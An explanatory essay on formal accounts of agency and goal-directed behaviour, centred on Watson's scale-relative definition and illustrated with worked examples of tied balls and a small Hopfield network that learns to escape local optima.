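# How a system can be more of an agent than its parts: formal accounts of agency and goal-directed behaviour

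## What makes a system an agent, and what would make it more of one than its parts?

In the broad sense shared by biology, philosophy and computer science, an agent is a system that acts toward a goal and whose behaviour depends on its own internal state. Researchers use the word for people, but also for animals, single cells, ant colonies and robots, without having to assume that these have a conscious purpose. A goal here is a state that the system tends to reach despite disturbances, or a ranking of states that it tends to climb despite them.

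Some of these systems have others as parts, which raises the puzzle of how a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. When a woman walks to the kitchen for a glass of water, nothing but cells moves her legs, yet none of her cells has the goal of getting there. Some of her cells do seem to have goals of their own. In the late 1950s the biologist David Rogers filmed a neutrophil, a kind of immune cell, chasing a bacterium among red blood cells and finally engulfing it. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, finds it nearly impossible to watch the film without seeing a predator and its prey. But as Fulda points out in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, the neutrophil does not hunt for nourishment, and its hunting protects the health of the body it lives in.

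So both cells and the body they make up have goals, although cells carry out everything the body does. A family of formal accounts accepts this literally, holding that agency comes in degrees and that a whole can have more of it than its parts. What that could mean depends on how one defines a goal and an agent.

### Goals in torpedoes and bacteria

The modern idea of a goal in a mechanism came out of wartime engineering. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts how Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would extrapolate an aircraft's track to the point where a shell could meet it. They then wrote a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which calls behaviour purposeful when it may be interpreted as aimed at a final condition in which the object has a particular relation, in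 space or time, to something outside it. A torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully by this definition. A clock does not, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands have no final condition to move toward.

Most such behaviour works by negative feedback. At each moment the gap between the object and its goal controls what the object does next, and the correction shrinks the gap. If the feedback is poorly damped, the machine overshoots, corrects too hard, overshoots further on the other side, and swings ever wider until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients who have cerebellar disease, whose hand swings more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. None of this requires the future to act on the present, and a torpedo can be deterministic and still purposeful. They admit that "may be interpreted" is a vague phrase to base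 a definition on, but they keep it because they think the concept is too useful to lose.

Later writers looked for marks of agency that an observer could test, and settled on persistence and plasticity. In Fulda's wording, persistence is the ability to reach a goal by maintaining a trajectory despite perturbations, and plasticity is the ability to reach it by changing the trajectory to compensate for them. A bacterium in a nutrient gradient shows both. *Escherichia coli* swims in a roughly straight line, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. It keeps a short chemical memory of recent concentrations, and delays the next tumble while the concentration is rising. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts toward the food. It shows persistence by resuming this drift after being jostled, and plasticity by reaching the food through a different series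 of runs if the food is moved to the other side of the dish. A system passes this counterfactual test if, other things being equal, it would have made a different movement had the goal required one.

However, even simple systems can have both marks. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any point on the rim, and returns there if someone pushes it. Few people would call it an agent. Definitions of agency differ mostly in what they add to exclude the marble, and some do not try to exclude it.

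### What to do with a thermostat

A household thermostat is a convenient test of what counts as an agent, because it clearly has a goal in the cybernetic sense. When the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a switch, which starts the boiler. As the room warms, the strip straightens and opens the switch.

Absolute definitions answer with a list of conditions that a system meets or fails, whoever happens to be looking. The best known of these dates from 2009, when Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed three. By individuality they mean that the system itself produces and maintains the boundary between it and its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry means that it actively modulates its exchange with the environment, at least some of the time. Normativity means that it does so according to a norm of its own, at which it can fail. They put the asymmetry into equations:

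dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which the two affect each other. The first two lines are symmetrical. In the third, the agent's own state changes p, the few conditions within its reach, over some interval T. The environment has no equivalent line. A diver on a cliff uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to free fall. Someone who slips off the same cliff falls in almost exactly the same way, but the third line does not apply to that fall.

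Each condition excludes a different case. Gas in a container has no individuality, because the container sets its limits. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis is an individual, and the osmosis may benefit it, but the cell is not the active source of the process. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from the person but is not governed by any norm. The bacterium meets all the conditions, provided that its swimming depends on its metabolism and helps sustain that metabolism.

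A thermostat fails this test. It modulates the flow of heat, but the manufacturer decides which bits of metal belong to it and the householder decides which temperature is right. If the room freezes, the thermostat is unharmed. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a system's identity cannot come from an observer, because the observer must already be an individual, and if its identity also comes from an observer, the regress never ends. Fulda takes a similar but slightly softer view, on which thermostats are purposive systems but not agents, because their goals are derivative, fixed from outside by design, rather than intrinsic. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounds agency in self-maintaining organisation. None of these accounts ranks agents, so although a neutrophil and the body it patrols would both seem to satisfy the three conditions, the conditions do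 not determine which is more of an agent.

A definition of agency can also be absolute and much less demanding. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) defines an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting incoming data into categories is enough to count as modelling. A thermostat therefore seems to qualify, at the lowest level, since it sorts temperatures into too cold and warm enough, and the sorting governs what it does to the room next. More complex models make more complex agents, so agency comes in degrees, and an anthill can be an agent as well as the ants. The account has trouble with the simplest systems. Barzegar and colleagues rule out elementary particles because they have no parts, but then allow that a single electron would count, with position and spin as its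 two degrees of freedom. An atom counts only if one regards it as a composite rather than a unit. They embrace this and call the account perspectival, but it weakens the threshold for agency, because whether a system meets it depends on how the system is described.

Observer-relative accounts start from how an observer describes a system. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* describes two ways of thinking about whether a person has a certain belief. It may be an objective matter of what is inside him, like whether he has a certain virus, or it may be more like whether he has style or talent. Dennett's earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) examined systems whose behaviour one can at least sometimes predict by ascribing beliefs to them. He called this strategy the intentional stance. The observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its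 place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. People take a physical stance toward the weather and a design stance toward most computers. They take the intentional stance because it works, according to the summary of Dennett's view in *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books.

Dennett counts a thermostat as an agent. Looking back in the magazine Philosophy Now, he describes it as a thing that "wants" to maintain a temperature and regularly updates its "belief" about the present one. His criterion is pragmatic. As Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts if assuming that it will behave rationally yields useful predictions. Bennett suggests a limit to this broad criterion in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs.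 Saying that it is after food shows what these have in common, which physiology alone is unlikely to do. Describing a thermostat by its goal adds no such insight, because one bimetallic strip and one switch already explain everything it does.

Whether the stance is useful depends on the system being observed, not on the observer's whim. Ball imagines dropping a cannonball and a pigeon from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws predict the whole path of the cannonball, but for the pigeon it is better to start by assuming that it does not want to hit the ground. (Later work on artificial agents turns the stance into formal definitions.) Still, an observer can find the stance useful for both a cell and the body it belongs to without learning which is more of an agent.

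The scale-relative approach focuses entirely on that comparison. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, takes a whole, a stated set of parts and a goal for each part, and asks whether the way the parts fit together lets them do better what they were already doing. He declines to say where agency begins, and his question applies whether or not anyone regards the parts as agents.

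Unlike the others, Watson's account implies that the thermostat, though goal-directed, is no more of an agent than its parts. The metal strip tends toward the shape that suits its temperature, and it reaches that shape just as well on a workbench as on the wall. The assembly warms the room but brings no part nearer to its own resting state. Watson accepts that assigning the parts other goals might give another result. He also concedes that the approach looks like "robbing Peter to pay Paul", since it avoids assuming a norm for the whole only by assuming norms for the parts. Another drawback is that the woman's errand to the kitchen matters in this account only through what it does for her cells.

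### Balls on slopes

Watson illustrates this with a set of balls, each on its own slope. If the balls are independent, each rolls to the bottom. If some are tied together, one ball rolling down may drag another up, and the set can come to rest with several balls still short of the bottom.

An invented example has four balls, A, B, C and D. Each ball has its own track, which slopes down from a crest in the middle to a left end (L) and a right end (R). The two ends are equally deep, so only the cords between balls can bias a ball towards one end. A strong cord joins A to B, another joins C to D, and weak cords join A to C and B to D. A cord is slack when its two balls are at the same end and taut when they are at opposite ends.

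The *state space* is the set of all 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations, together with a rule that two states are neighbours if they differ in the position of only one ball. Each cord is a *constraint*, a relation between two parts that some joint states satisfy and others violate. *Frustration* is the total weight of the violated constraints. With a weight of 3 for each strong cord and 1 for each weak one, the sixteen states have the following frustration values.

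| Arrangement | Example (A, B, C, D) | Number of states | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four balls at one end | LLLL | 2 | 0 |
| A and B at one end, C and D at the other | LLRR | 2 | 2 |
| One strong cord taut | LLLR | 8 | 4 |
| Both strong cords taut | LRLR | 4 | 6 or 8 |

The rule that gives each state its score is the *objective function*, and lower scores are better. Suppose that at each step the ball that moves is the one that lowers the total most, and that no ball moves if none would lower it. From LLLR, ball D crosses over and the system comes to rest at LLLL with no frustration. In LLRR, two weak cords are taut, but moving any ball would slacken one weak cord and tighten a strong one, raising the total from 2 to 4. The system therefore stays at LLRR, which is a *local optimum*, a state that no single move improves even though better states exist elsewhere.

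A state where the dynamics comes to rest is an *attractor*, and the starting states that lead to it make up its *basin*. LLLL and LLRR are both attractors. The basin of LLLL contains at least LLLL and its four neighbours, while the basin of LLRR contains only LLRR. Yet the system can get from LLRR to LLLL in two moves. If C crosses and then D, frustration rises from 2 to 4 and then falls to 0. A system that did this reliably, accepting the worse state because of where it leads, would show *delayed gratification*. In Watson's account, a whole must be capable of this to be more agential than its parts.

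### Not the same as complex, powerful or irreducible

The claim that a whole is more of an agent than its parts is easy to confuse with several other claims. One is that the whole is more *complex* than its parts. Any four tied balls are more complex than one ball, and adding a tangle of cords would make them more complex still, quite possibly with more frustration at rest. Barzegar and colleagues let agency grow with the complexity of a system's model, but for Watson complexity alone does not make a system more of an agent.

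A whole may be more *powerful* than its parts, meaning it has larger effects on its surroundings. A cyclone flattens towns, which no parcel of air could do, and it sustains itself for days. Ball uses the cyclone to distinguish altering an environment from pursuing a goal in it.

*Irreducibility* is the harder case. Where ball A ends up depends on B and C, and through them on D, so an account of A alone cannot determine it. The final arrangement is a property of the whole set, but this is as true of LLRR, where the balls are stuck, as of LLLL. Watson therefore separates the question of whether a behaviour belongs to the whole from the question of whether it is agential. To be agential, the behaviour must be better for the parts, not merely different. He does not need irreducibility in the stronger sense, which is that no mechanical account of the parts could explain what the whole does now.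 He assumes throughout that such an account may exist.

His main biological example is the one that the puzzle began with, cells forming a body. Suppose a cell's goal is to survive and reproduce. Cells in a loose colony get in each other's way because food is limited and their interests conflict. Organised as a body, they number in the tens of trillions and last for decades on dry land, which single-celled organisms don't normally manage. The parts seem to be doing better at what they do anyway. This is less clear for individual cells. A heart muscle cell hardly ever divides, and whether the body has served or sacrificed that cell's goals depends on how one combines the goals of many parts into a single score.

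## How can agency be measured against the goals of the parts?

Watson combines the goals of many parts into one score by adding up the constraints that an arrangement leaves unsatisfied. To justify this, he starts with a ball rolling over uneven ground, which nobody would call an agent, and builds his argument from there.

### From a stuck ball to a better outcome

The ball can move in two horizontal directions, x and y, which constrain each other much as the tied balls do. A move that lowers it along x may raise it more along y, so it can stop in a local optimum even if a deeper valley is nearby.

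Suppose an observer sees a ball roll up a slope, cross a ridge and drop into a deeper valley. Gravity and the slope alone cannot explain the climb, so the observer must have left something out. Watson divides the variables into external ones, which the observer can see, and internal ones, which are hidden. Here, position and slope are external, and velocity might be internal. Someone who knew all the variables would find only ordinary mechanics. Watson accepts that, on this view, agency depends partly on which variables the observer has measured.

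Watson requires the hidden state to make the behaviour better as well as different, because hidden variables could send a ball anywhere. A ball with a lopsided weight inside might roll uphill and come to rest on a high ledge, which is surprising but does not meet the requirement. The ball must get further down than it would have without the hidden state. If its detours also fit the particular landscape, he describes the hidden state as knowledge of that landscape. Requiring an improvement makes the observer matter less than it first seems, because the ball still ends up lower even after someone measures its velocity and the climb is no longer surprising.

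We need a reason to count lower as better. Biologists usually judge what is better by what helps an organism survive and reproduce. Some researchers tie agency to self-preservation or persistence alone, so that they can assess hurricanes, societies and ecosystems too. Watson finds both standards too limiting and bases his on what the parts already tend to do. Each of the tied balls tends to roll down its own slope, so one arrangement of the whole set is better than another if it gets more of them further down. More generally, each part tends to satisfy the constraints acting on it, and an arrangement is better if it satisfies more of these constraints at once.

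On the resulting *scale-relative* definition of agency, a whole is more agential than its parts to the extent that its organisation lets them do more fully what they already tended to do, despite the constraints between them. Watson also offers a stricter version, on which the parts must be able to acquire this organisation themselves. *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) treats the stricter version as Watson's definition. Both versions use the same measurement, but the stricter one excludes systems organised entirely by an engineer.

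When the standard is taken from the parts, the objective function, which describes how good the result is, comes from the original constraints between them. A system that moves only when this function improves can never leave a local optimum, so the dynamics of a system that reliably leaves one must be lowering some other quantity. *Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, 2024), which Watson co-wrote, states that the *energy function*, which describes what the system does, has to differ from the objective function. The energy function includes the hidden state as well as the original constraints. Such a system can steadily lower its energy while its objective score gets worse and then better.

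### Four units and their energies

The four tied balls can be rewritten as a network of four units, each with a value of +1 or −1. The objective function is

E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j

where s_i is the value of unit i, w_ij is the weight of the constraint between units i and j, and the sum counts each pair once. Let w12 = w34 = 2 and w13 = w24 = 0.5, with no constraint between the other pairs. When two constrained units agree, the product of their values is +1 and the constraint lowers E by its weight. When they disagree, it raises E by the same amount. E ranks the sixteen states in the same order as frustration does, because it equals twice the frustration minus 5, the total weight of the constraints.

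The states ++++ and −−−− score −5, where lower is better. The counterpart of LLRR is ++−−, which scores −(2 + 2 − 0.5 − 0.5) = −3 and is a local optimum, since flipping any one unit raises the score to 0. Flipping unit 1 and then unit 2 leads to −−−−, so the score rises by 3 before falling to −5, which is 2 lower than where it started.

Suppose an engineer now adds links of weight 2 between units 1 and 4 and between units 2 and 3. The dynamics then lower a new energy function, E′ = E − 2s_1s_4 − 2s_2s_3, but success is still measured by E.

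| State on the route | Objective function E | New energy function E′ |
|---|---|---|
| ++−− | −3 | +1 |
| −+−− | 0 | 0 |
| −−−− | −5 | −9 |

The network now goes from ++−− to −−−− without help because each step lowers E′. An observer who knew only the original constraints would see it pass through a worse state on the way to a better one. The added links serve the same role as the ball's hidden state. However, the engineer had to know where the good states were to choose these links, so the network meets the looser version of Watson's definition but not the stricter one. How parts could form such links without a designer is a separate problem.

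Watson puts his measure in words, as a comparison of the total frustration at equilibrium under the original organisation and under a new one. One way to write it is

A = ⟨E(s*)⟩_old − ⟨E(s*)⟩_new

where s* is a state at which the system comes to rest and the angle brackets stand for the average over starting states. E is the original objective function in both terms. Since lower scores are better, a positive A means that the new organisation serves the parts better.

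To apply this to the network, we assume that all sixteen starting states are equally likely and that the unit that moves is always the one that lowers the energy most. The original network then ends at an energy of −5 from fourteen starting states and −3 from the other two, for an average of −4.75. The table compares it with two reorganised networks, one with the added links described above and one with added links of the same size but opposite sign. For each resting state listed, the state with every sign reversed is also a resting state.

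| Added links (1–4 and 2–3) | Resting states and their scores on E | Average score | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ++++ (−5), ++−− (−3) | −4.75 | – |
| Weight +2 | ++++ (−5) | −5.00 | +0.25 |
| Weight −2 | ++++ (−5), ++−− (−3), +−+− (+3) | −2.50 | −2.25 |

Both sets of links change the network's behaviour, but only the first improves it.

The value of A depends on how the system moves. If the network takes a random energy-lowering step instead of the steepest one, the original organisation ends up at −3 half the time. Its average is then −4, and the helpful links bring A to 1 rather than 0.25. A reported value means little without the rule of movement and the range of starting states.

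A also leaves out the route. Two further numbers describe a path that starts at a resting state of the old organisation, s_0, and ends at a resting state of the new one, s_T:

height climbed = max E(s_t) − E(s_0)

net gain = E(s_0) − E(s_T)

The path from ++−− has a height of 3 and a net gain of 2. Delayed gratification requires both to be positive, and it should be checked separately because a network can improve its average without ever climbing. Under the random rule, three quarters of the improvement comes from starting states higher up, from which the old network sometimes rolls into the shallow valley but the new one always reaches the deep one. The other quarter comes from escaping the shallow valley. So if delayed gratification is essential to agency, as Watson holds, a positive A is not sufficient evidence of agency.

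### Momentum and random shaking

Momentum is the least impressive hidden state that Watson allows. A ball that rolls down a long slope picks up speed, which may carry it over a small bump into a deeper valley. Its velocity is a crude record of the slopes it has crossed, and this record is useful if the slopes ahead are similar. On other ground, the same speed could carry the ball out of a deep valley into a shallow one. Velocity also has only one direction at a time, so the earlier record is lost once the ball turns. Watson counts this as agency only slightly above zero, which fits his refusal to draw a threshold.

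A system at the other end of Watson's scale has detailed knowledge of the landscape. It can make long excursions through states that look terrible because it can identify the few that lead somewhere better. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, objects that such an ideal optimiser would be entirely predictable and so would lack the freedom of an agent. The objection matters only if agency requires unpredictability. Watson's account doesn't require it, since it assumes from the beginning that someone who knew all the variables could predict the system.

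Random shaking is a harder case. Watson excludes it because it is unrelated to the features of the landscape, but the formula for A does not. If the original network settles by the steepest steps, has one unit flipped at random, and settles again, it always finishes at −5. From ++−−, any flip leads to a state at 0, and the steepest step from there leads to −5. From ++++, any flip leads to a state from which the network returns to −5. The shaken network therefore scores the same 0.25 as the network with carefully chosen links. The effect is not limited to tiny examples. Buckley and colleagues point to simulated annealing, an optimisation method that imitates the slow cooling of a metal and, like a real cooling metal, finds solutions better than local optima.

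They respond that the system must not only reach a good result but also get better at finding solutions with experience. For the purposes of this argument, a piece of metal that has been annealed ten times is no better at annealing than it was the first time. Watson's condition that the detours fit the landscape suggests another test, changing the landscape. Suppose the two weak constraints in the network reverse, so that units 1 and 3 now tend to differ, and so do units 2 and 4. Shaking still gains 0.25, because it never depended on the old constraints. The added links, which helped before, now worsen the average from −4.75 to −2.5. This drop in performance is a sign that the links had stored something about the earlier constraints.

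So there are good reasons to exclude random shaking, but they depend on how a system reaches its result. Anyone who measures only the final scores cannot apply them.

### Which parts, and which goals?

Watson concedes that the agency of an organism could be different, or absent, if we defined the agency of its parts differently. In the four-unit network, if we treat units 1 and 2 as one part and units 3 and 4 as another, each of which flips as a block, the step from ++−− to −−−− becomes a single move downhill from −3 to −5. This leaves no local optima to escape, so A is zero for any new organisation that also reaches −5, even though the same step counts as delayed gratification when the parts are single units.

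*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) reports that some philosophers and scientists have argued that individual minds are composed of agentic subsystems. If so, there is no privileged level at which to locate agency. Watson can accept that, because he only compares one level with another. But this also means that a value of A for a body measured against its cells cannot be ranked against a value for a colony measured against its insects, since the two values may not share a unit.

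Biology may still offer grounds for preferring some parts to others. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test for whether something is a candidate for having goals. It passes if it can maintain itself and reproduce after being isolated and placed at random in its normal environment. A human gene fails, because a cell can copy it only if it sits in the right place among the right machinery. Organs mostly fail too, because surgeons must reconnect a transplanted organ to a blood supply and other systems. Many cells pass, although a long motor neuron does not. A whole honeybee hive also passes, as beekeepers routinely move hives. This agrees with Watson's remark that his approach is more natural for cells than for organs, since cells have an evolutionary history as individuals.

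The test is still partly arbitrary, because someone has to decide what counts as the normal environment. Bourrat and Barron admit this and compare it to an unsolved problem in the philosophy of probability, how to choose which class of cases an event belongs to. Their test would also disqualify the balls and the four units, because they do not maintain themselves or reproduce. For Watson, these are legitimate parts because any tendency can serve as a goal.

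Choosing the parts does not determine their goals. An observer could keep the four-unit network and its movements the same but decide that the goal of units 1 and 3 is to differ, and likewise for units 2 and 4. Then ++++ scores −3 and ++−− scores −5, and the helpful links have an A of −0.25. Watson replies that even if the goals of the parts are arbitrary, how well the whole serves them is objective once they are fixed. This is correct, but it would be a weak defence by itself, because an observer could make almost any system agential by choosing suitable goals.

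His better defence is the rule that the goals should come from what the parts already do. If someone cuts the two strong links in the network, units 1 and 3 settle into agreement, so the observer who said that their goal was to differ was wrong about how they behave. The rule is harder to apply to cells, because a cell tends to do several things. Bourrat and Barron give the example of a cheetah, whose goal could be to catch its prey or to produce offspring, depending on the time horizon. Similarly, a cell's goal could be to take up sugar, to divide, or to leave descendants a year from now. An organisation may serve one of these goals and frustrate another.

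One can also ask why the goals of the parts should be the standard. *Mind Everywhere* defines an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals. It counts a collection of parts as an agent if they are integrated well enough to achieve goals that differ from the parts' own goals in scale or in the kind of problem. On this definition, the woman's errand to the kitchen can count directly as her goal. Watson's definition does not allow this, but it spares him from having to establish independently what the whole is trying to do.

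### Parts that lose

A total can improve while some parts do worse. In the move from ++−− to −−−−, every unit gains, because each satisfies a weak constraint it violated before. If an outside force also biases unit 1 towards +1 with a weight of 0.75, the total still improves, from −3.75 to −4.25. But unit 1's own score, counting only the bias and the constraints that involve it, gets worse, from −2.25 to −1.75. Watson's definition doesn't require every part to gain, so this move counts in favour of the whole.

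Other ways of scoring groups have the same feature. In *The Sigma Profile* (2008), a formal scheme for studying organisation at several scales, σ stands for the degree to which an agent has reached the goals that an observer ascribes to it. The friction between agents A and B is

φ_A,B = (−Δσ_A − Δσ_B) / 2

where Δσ is the change in satisfaction. If A gains 3 and B loses 1, friction is −1, which counts as an improvement even though B is worse off. Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents*, found losers of this kind in simulation. Their agents could share utility with one another, which gave each an incentive to consider choices that were worse for itself and better for the group. Sharing raised both individual and group payoffs compared with no sharing. When the researchers then introduced greedy defectors, the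 average individual payoff went up again, but at the expense of the agents that went on sharing.

In a human embryo, the cells between the developing fingers die, which separates the fingers. Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022), in *Design for an Individual*, explain that before multicellular organisms evolved, natural selection favoured cells that survived and reproduced. Afterwards, it favoured cells that served the organism, even when this suppressed their own survival and reproduction. If a cell's goal is to survive and reproduce, the cells between the fingers have failed, regardless of what the body achieves.

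One reply is that these cells have lost nothing that matters, because they carry the same genes as the cells that reproduce. Watson and colleagues accept that shared genes can explain why body cells behave altruistically, but deny that they explain how such bodies first evolved, or how cells with a nucleus arose from unrelated partners. The reply is also a weak defence of the measure because it treats genes, rather than cells, as the parts with goals, and genes do badly on Bourrat and Barron's test.

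It is more defensible to keep the cells' original goals and admit that the whole serves them unevenly than to reply that the dying cell has a new goal because its role in the embryo is to die at the right time. The comparison was meant to credit the body for helping its cells do what they did before they became parts of it, and changing their goals would remove that credit. The results should include how many parts gain and how much the worst-off part loses, alongside the total. Adding the scores also assumes that one part's gain can offset another's loss, which is especially contentious when the parts are agents with utilities of their own.

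### Are the parts supposed to do better?

Watson raises a more basic objection to his own account, which is that we may have no grounds for saying a ball is supposed to go further downhill. Perhaps it is supposed to get stuck, since that is what it does. Similarly, stress may be just another state of a cell rather than a sign that something is wrong. The objection also applies to the distinction between energy and objective functions. A sceptic can say that the original objective function was only the energy function of one system, not a problem to solve, and that adding links produces another system with another energy function.

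He answers by relying on the norm he has presumed for the parts, and claims only that the whole meets it better or worse. A sceptic can still reject the norm, in which case A measures only a difference between two systems.

A slightly better test is to remove a constraint and see what the part does. If the cord holding a ball halfway down its slope is cut, the ball rolls on. If the strong link between units 1 and 2 is cut in the state ++−−, unit 1 flips to agree with unit 3. In both cases something else was blocking the part's tendency, and anyone can check this without deciding what the part is supposed to do. By contrast, cutting the cords would not move a ball resting in a dip in its own slope. So there is a factual basis for calling a part *frustrated* when other parts prevent it from going where it otherwise would.

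For simple parts, the test provides what Watson needs, which is a direction of improvement that the observer has not invented. It does not show that a frustrated ball is worse off in any sense that should concern anyone. The test works less well for cells, because removing a cell's neighbours may also remove the signals and nutrients that keep it alive. The cell's behaviour may then result from damage rather than from a tendency that its neighbours had been blocking.

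### Conflict among parts and surprise to the whole

Watson distinguishes his approach from that of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who also describes living systems as containing information about their environment. In Friston's theory, an organism has a model that assigns probabilities to what it may sense, and it acts to keep its *surprise* low. Kapelko gives the usual definition of surprise as a negative log-likelihood:

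surprise = −ln p(o)

where p(o) is the probability that the model gives to the observation o. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. *Variational free energy* is an upper limit on surprise that a system can estimate when it cannot calculate the surprise itself. The system can lower surprise through perception, by changing its model to fit the world, or through action, by changing the world to fit its model.

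Free energy and the four-unit network's energy function are different quantities, despite the similar names. Surprise is defined for a system and its model of its surroundings. Calculating it does not require dividing the system into parts with conflicting tendencies, whereas Watson's score depends on those conflicts. Suppose the network is in state ++−−, its surroundings send it the same signal at every moment, and its model gives that signal a probability of 0.99. Its surprise is about 0.01, close to the minimum. Its two weak constraints are still violated, and predicting the signal better would not resolve them.

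A colony's frustration can also fall while its surprise rises, at least until its model is updated. If a colony of cells reorganises and spreads onto dry land, its cells may find more food and compete less with one another, while the colony meets conditions to which its old model gave a very low probability. Giving each cell its own model could bring the two accounts closer, because conflict with a neighbour would then count as surprise for that cell. That would require choosing the parts first, as Watson does, and deciding how to combine their scores.

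## How can parts become organised this way without a designer?

On Watson's stricter definition, the parts must form useful links themselves, even though no part has access to the whole system's score. He proposes that they do this through a kind of learning that needs no teacher or reward. It strengthens whatever combination the parts settle into, good or bad. It is not obvious why this should lead to better combinations rather than entrench the old ones, and under some conditions it does entrench them.

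### Two uses of one network

The four-unit network is a small Hopfield network, a type that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. The weight between two units is the same in both directions, and the units update one at a time, each taking a value determined by the weighted sum of its neighbours' values. No update can raise the energy, so the network always reaches a state that further updates don't change.

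Hopfield used such networks as memories. To store a black-and-white picture of the letter A, one adds to each weight the product of the values that the two units it connects have in the picture. This makes the link between two pixels more positive if they are the same colour and more negative if they are not. The picture becomes an attractor, so a network that starts from a smudged A settles into the clean one. This way of changing weights is called *Hebbian learning*, after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when they fire at about the same time. Each change depends only on the values of the two units, not on how good the pattern is.

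In 1985 Hopfield and David Tank also used these networks to solve problems such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. They set the weights to represent the problem's constraints and let the network settle. The resting state is a solution, but often only a local optimum. The two uses seem to conflict, because a memory needs many attractors, one for each pattern, while an ideal optimiser would have just one.

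Watson, Buckley and Mills (2009) nevertheless combined them in *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*. Their network represents a problem, settles into one local optimum after another, and stores each one as if it were a picture to remember. They called this "self-modelling". Later papers, including *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, instead use the name *self-optimisation model*, which avoids a dispute over whether the network contains a model of itself.

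### Settle, learn a little, start again

The procedure has five steps.

1. Set the weights to the original constraints and keep a copy of them.
2. Give every unit a random value.
3. Update the units one at a time until the network comes to rest.
4. Add δs_i s_j to the weight between every two units i and j, where δ is a small positive number, the learning rate.
5. Return to step 2 with the changed weights.

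Each weight is then the sum of an original part and a learned part. The energy function uses the sum, whereas the objective function uses only the copy from step 1. Learning can therefore change which states the network reaches, but not the score of any state. Since step 2 wipes out the previous state, only the weights carry over from one round to the next.

Watson, Mills and Buckley, in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, tried this on a network of 100 units in 20 blocks of five. Links within a block had a weight of 1 and links between blocks a weight of 0.01. All the weights were positive, so the best states are the two in which all 100 units agree. These states are hard to reach because a block is very stable once its five units agree. The other four units in the block exert a total pull of 4 on each unit, while the 95 units outside exert at most 0.95. Each block can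 settle into either of two states, so the network has 2^20, or just over a million, local optima.

Without learning, only 0.08% of the rounds ended in a best state. After 150 rounds with a learning rate of 0.002, 95.8% did. No link can have changed by more than 150 × 0.002 = 0.3 in that time, but a small change is enough when there are so many links. If each link between blocks grows by a little over 0.03, the 95 units outside a block can together outweigh the four inside it.

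They also tested a network with no such pattern, in which each of 120 units had eight links on average, and each link was equally likely to favour agreement or disagreement. After 500 rounds of learning, the network had a new most common resting state, which scored better on the original constraints than 99.56% of the resting states it had reached before learning. This is a large improvement, but nobody knows the best possible score for these random networks, so it is unclear how much better the network could have done.

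### Learning in the four-unit network

The four-unit network is small enough to work out by hand. With the steepest steps, fourteen of its sixteen starts lead to ++++ or −−−−, and two to ++−− or its mirror image. Units 1 and 2 agree in all of these resting states, so their link grows in every round. Units 1 and 3 agree in fourteen cases and disagree in two, so their link grows on average by (14 − 2)/16 = 0.75 of the full amount. The same is true of units 1 and 4, which had no constraint between them to begin with. If L is the number of rounds times the learning rate, the weights become

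w12 = w34 = 2 + L

w13 = w24 = 0.5 + 0.75L

w14 = w23 = 0.75L

In the state ++−−, unit 2 holds unit 1 in place, while units 3 and 4 pull it the other way. The net pull holding unit 1 in place is (2 + L) − (0.5 + 0.75L) − 0.75L = 1.5 − 0.5L.

| L | w12 and w34 | w13 and w24 | w14 and w23 | Pull holding unit 1 in ++−− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

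The trap disappears once L exceeds 3, which takes just over 300 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01. At L = 4, the energies of ++−−, −+−− and −−−− are +1, 0 and −25, so the network moves steadily downhill from the old trap to a best state. Measured by the original constraints, this route still gets worse before it gets better, so the network now delays gratification. Its average score improves by exactly as much as it did with the engineer's links.

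This is only recall, because the network already reached the best states from fourteen of its sixteen starts before learning, and learning extended this to all sixteen.

It also depends on the rule of movement. Hopfield networks normally update their units in random order, and the four-unit network then ends up in the trap half the time. Units 1 and 3 agree in half of the resting states and disagree in the other half, so on average their link does not change. The same is true of the links between units 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. The link between units 1 and 2 still grows in every round, so the pull holding unit 1 in the trap becomes 1.5 + L, and learning makes the trap deeper. Strengthening whatever happens most often helps only if the network reaches better states more often than worse ones.

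### Why better states tend to be easier to reach

In networks built from many constraints between pairs, better optima usually have larger basins of attraction. A state that satisfies more constraints holds its units in place more firmly, so the network can start further away and still settle into it. In the block network, for example, the two best of the million or so local optima together attract 0.08% of the starts, roughly 400 times the 0.0002% they would attract if all the basins were equal.

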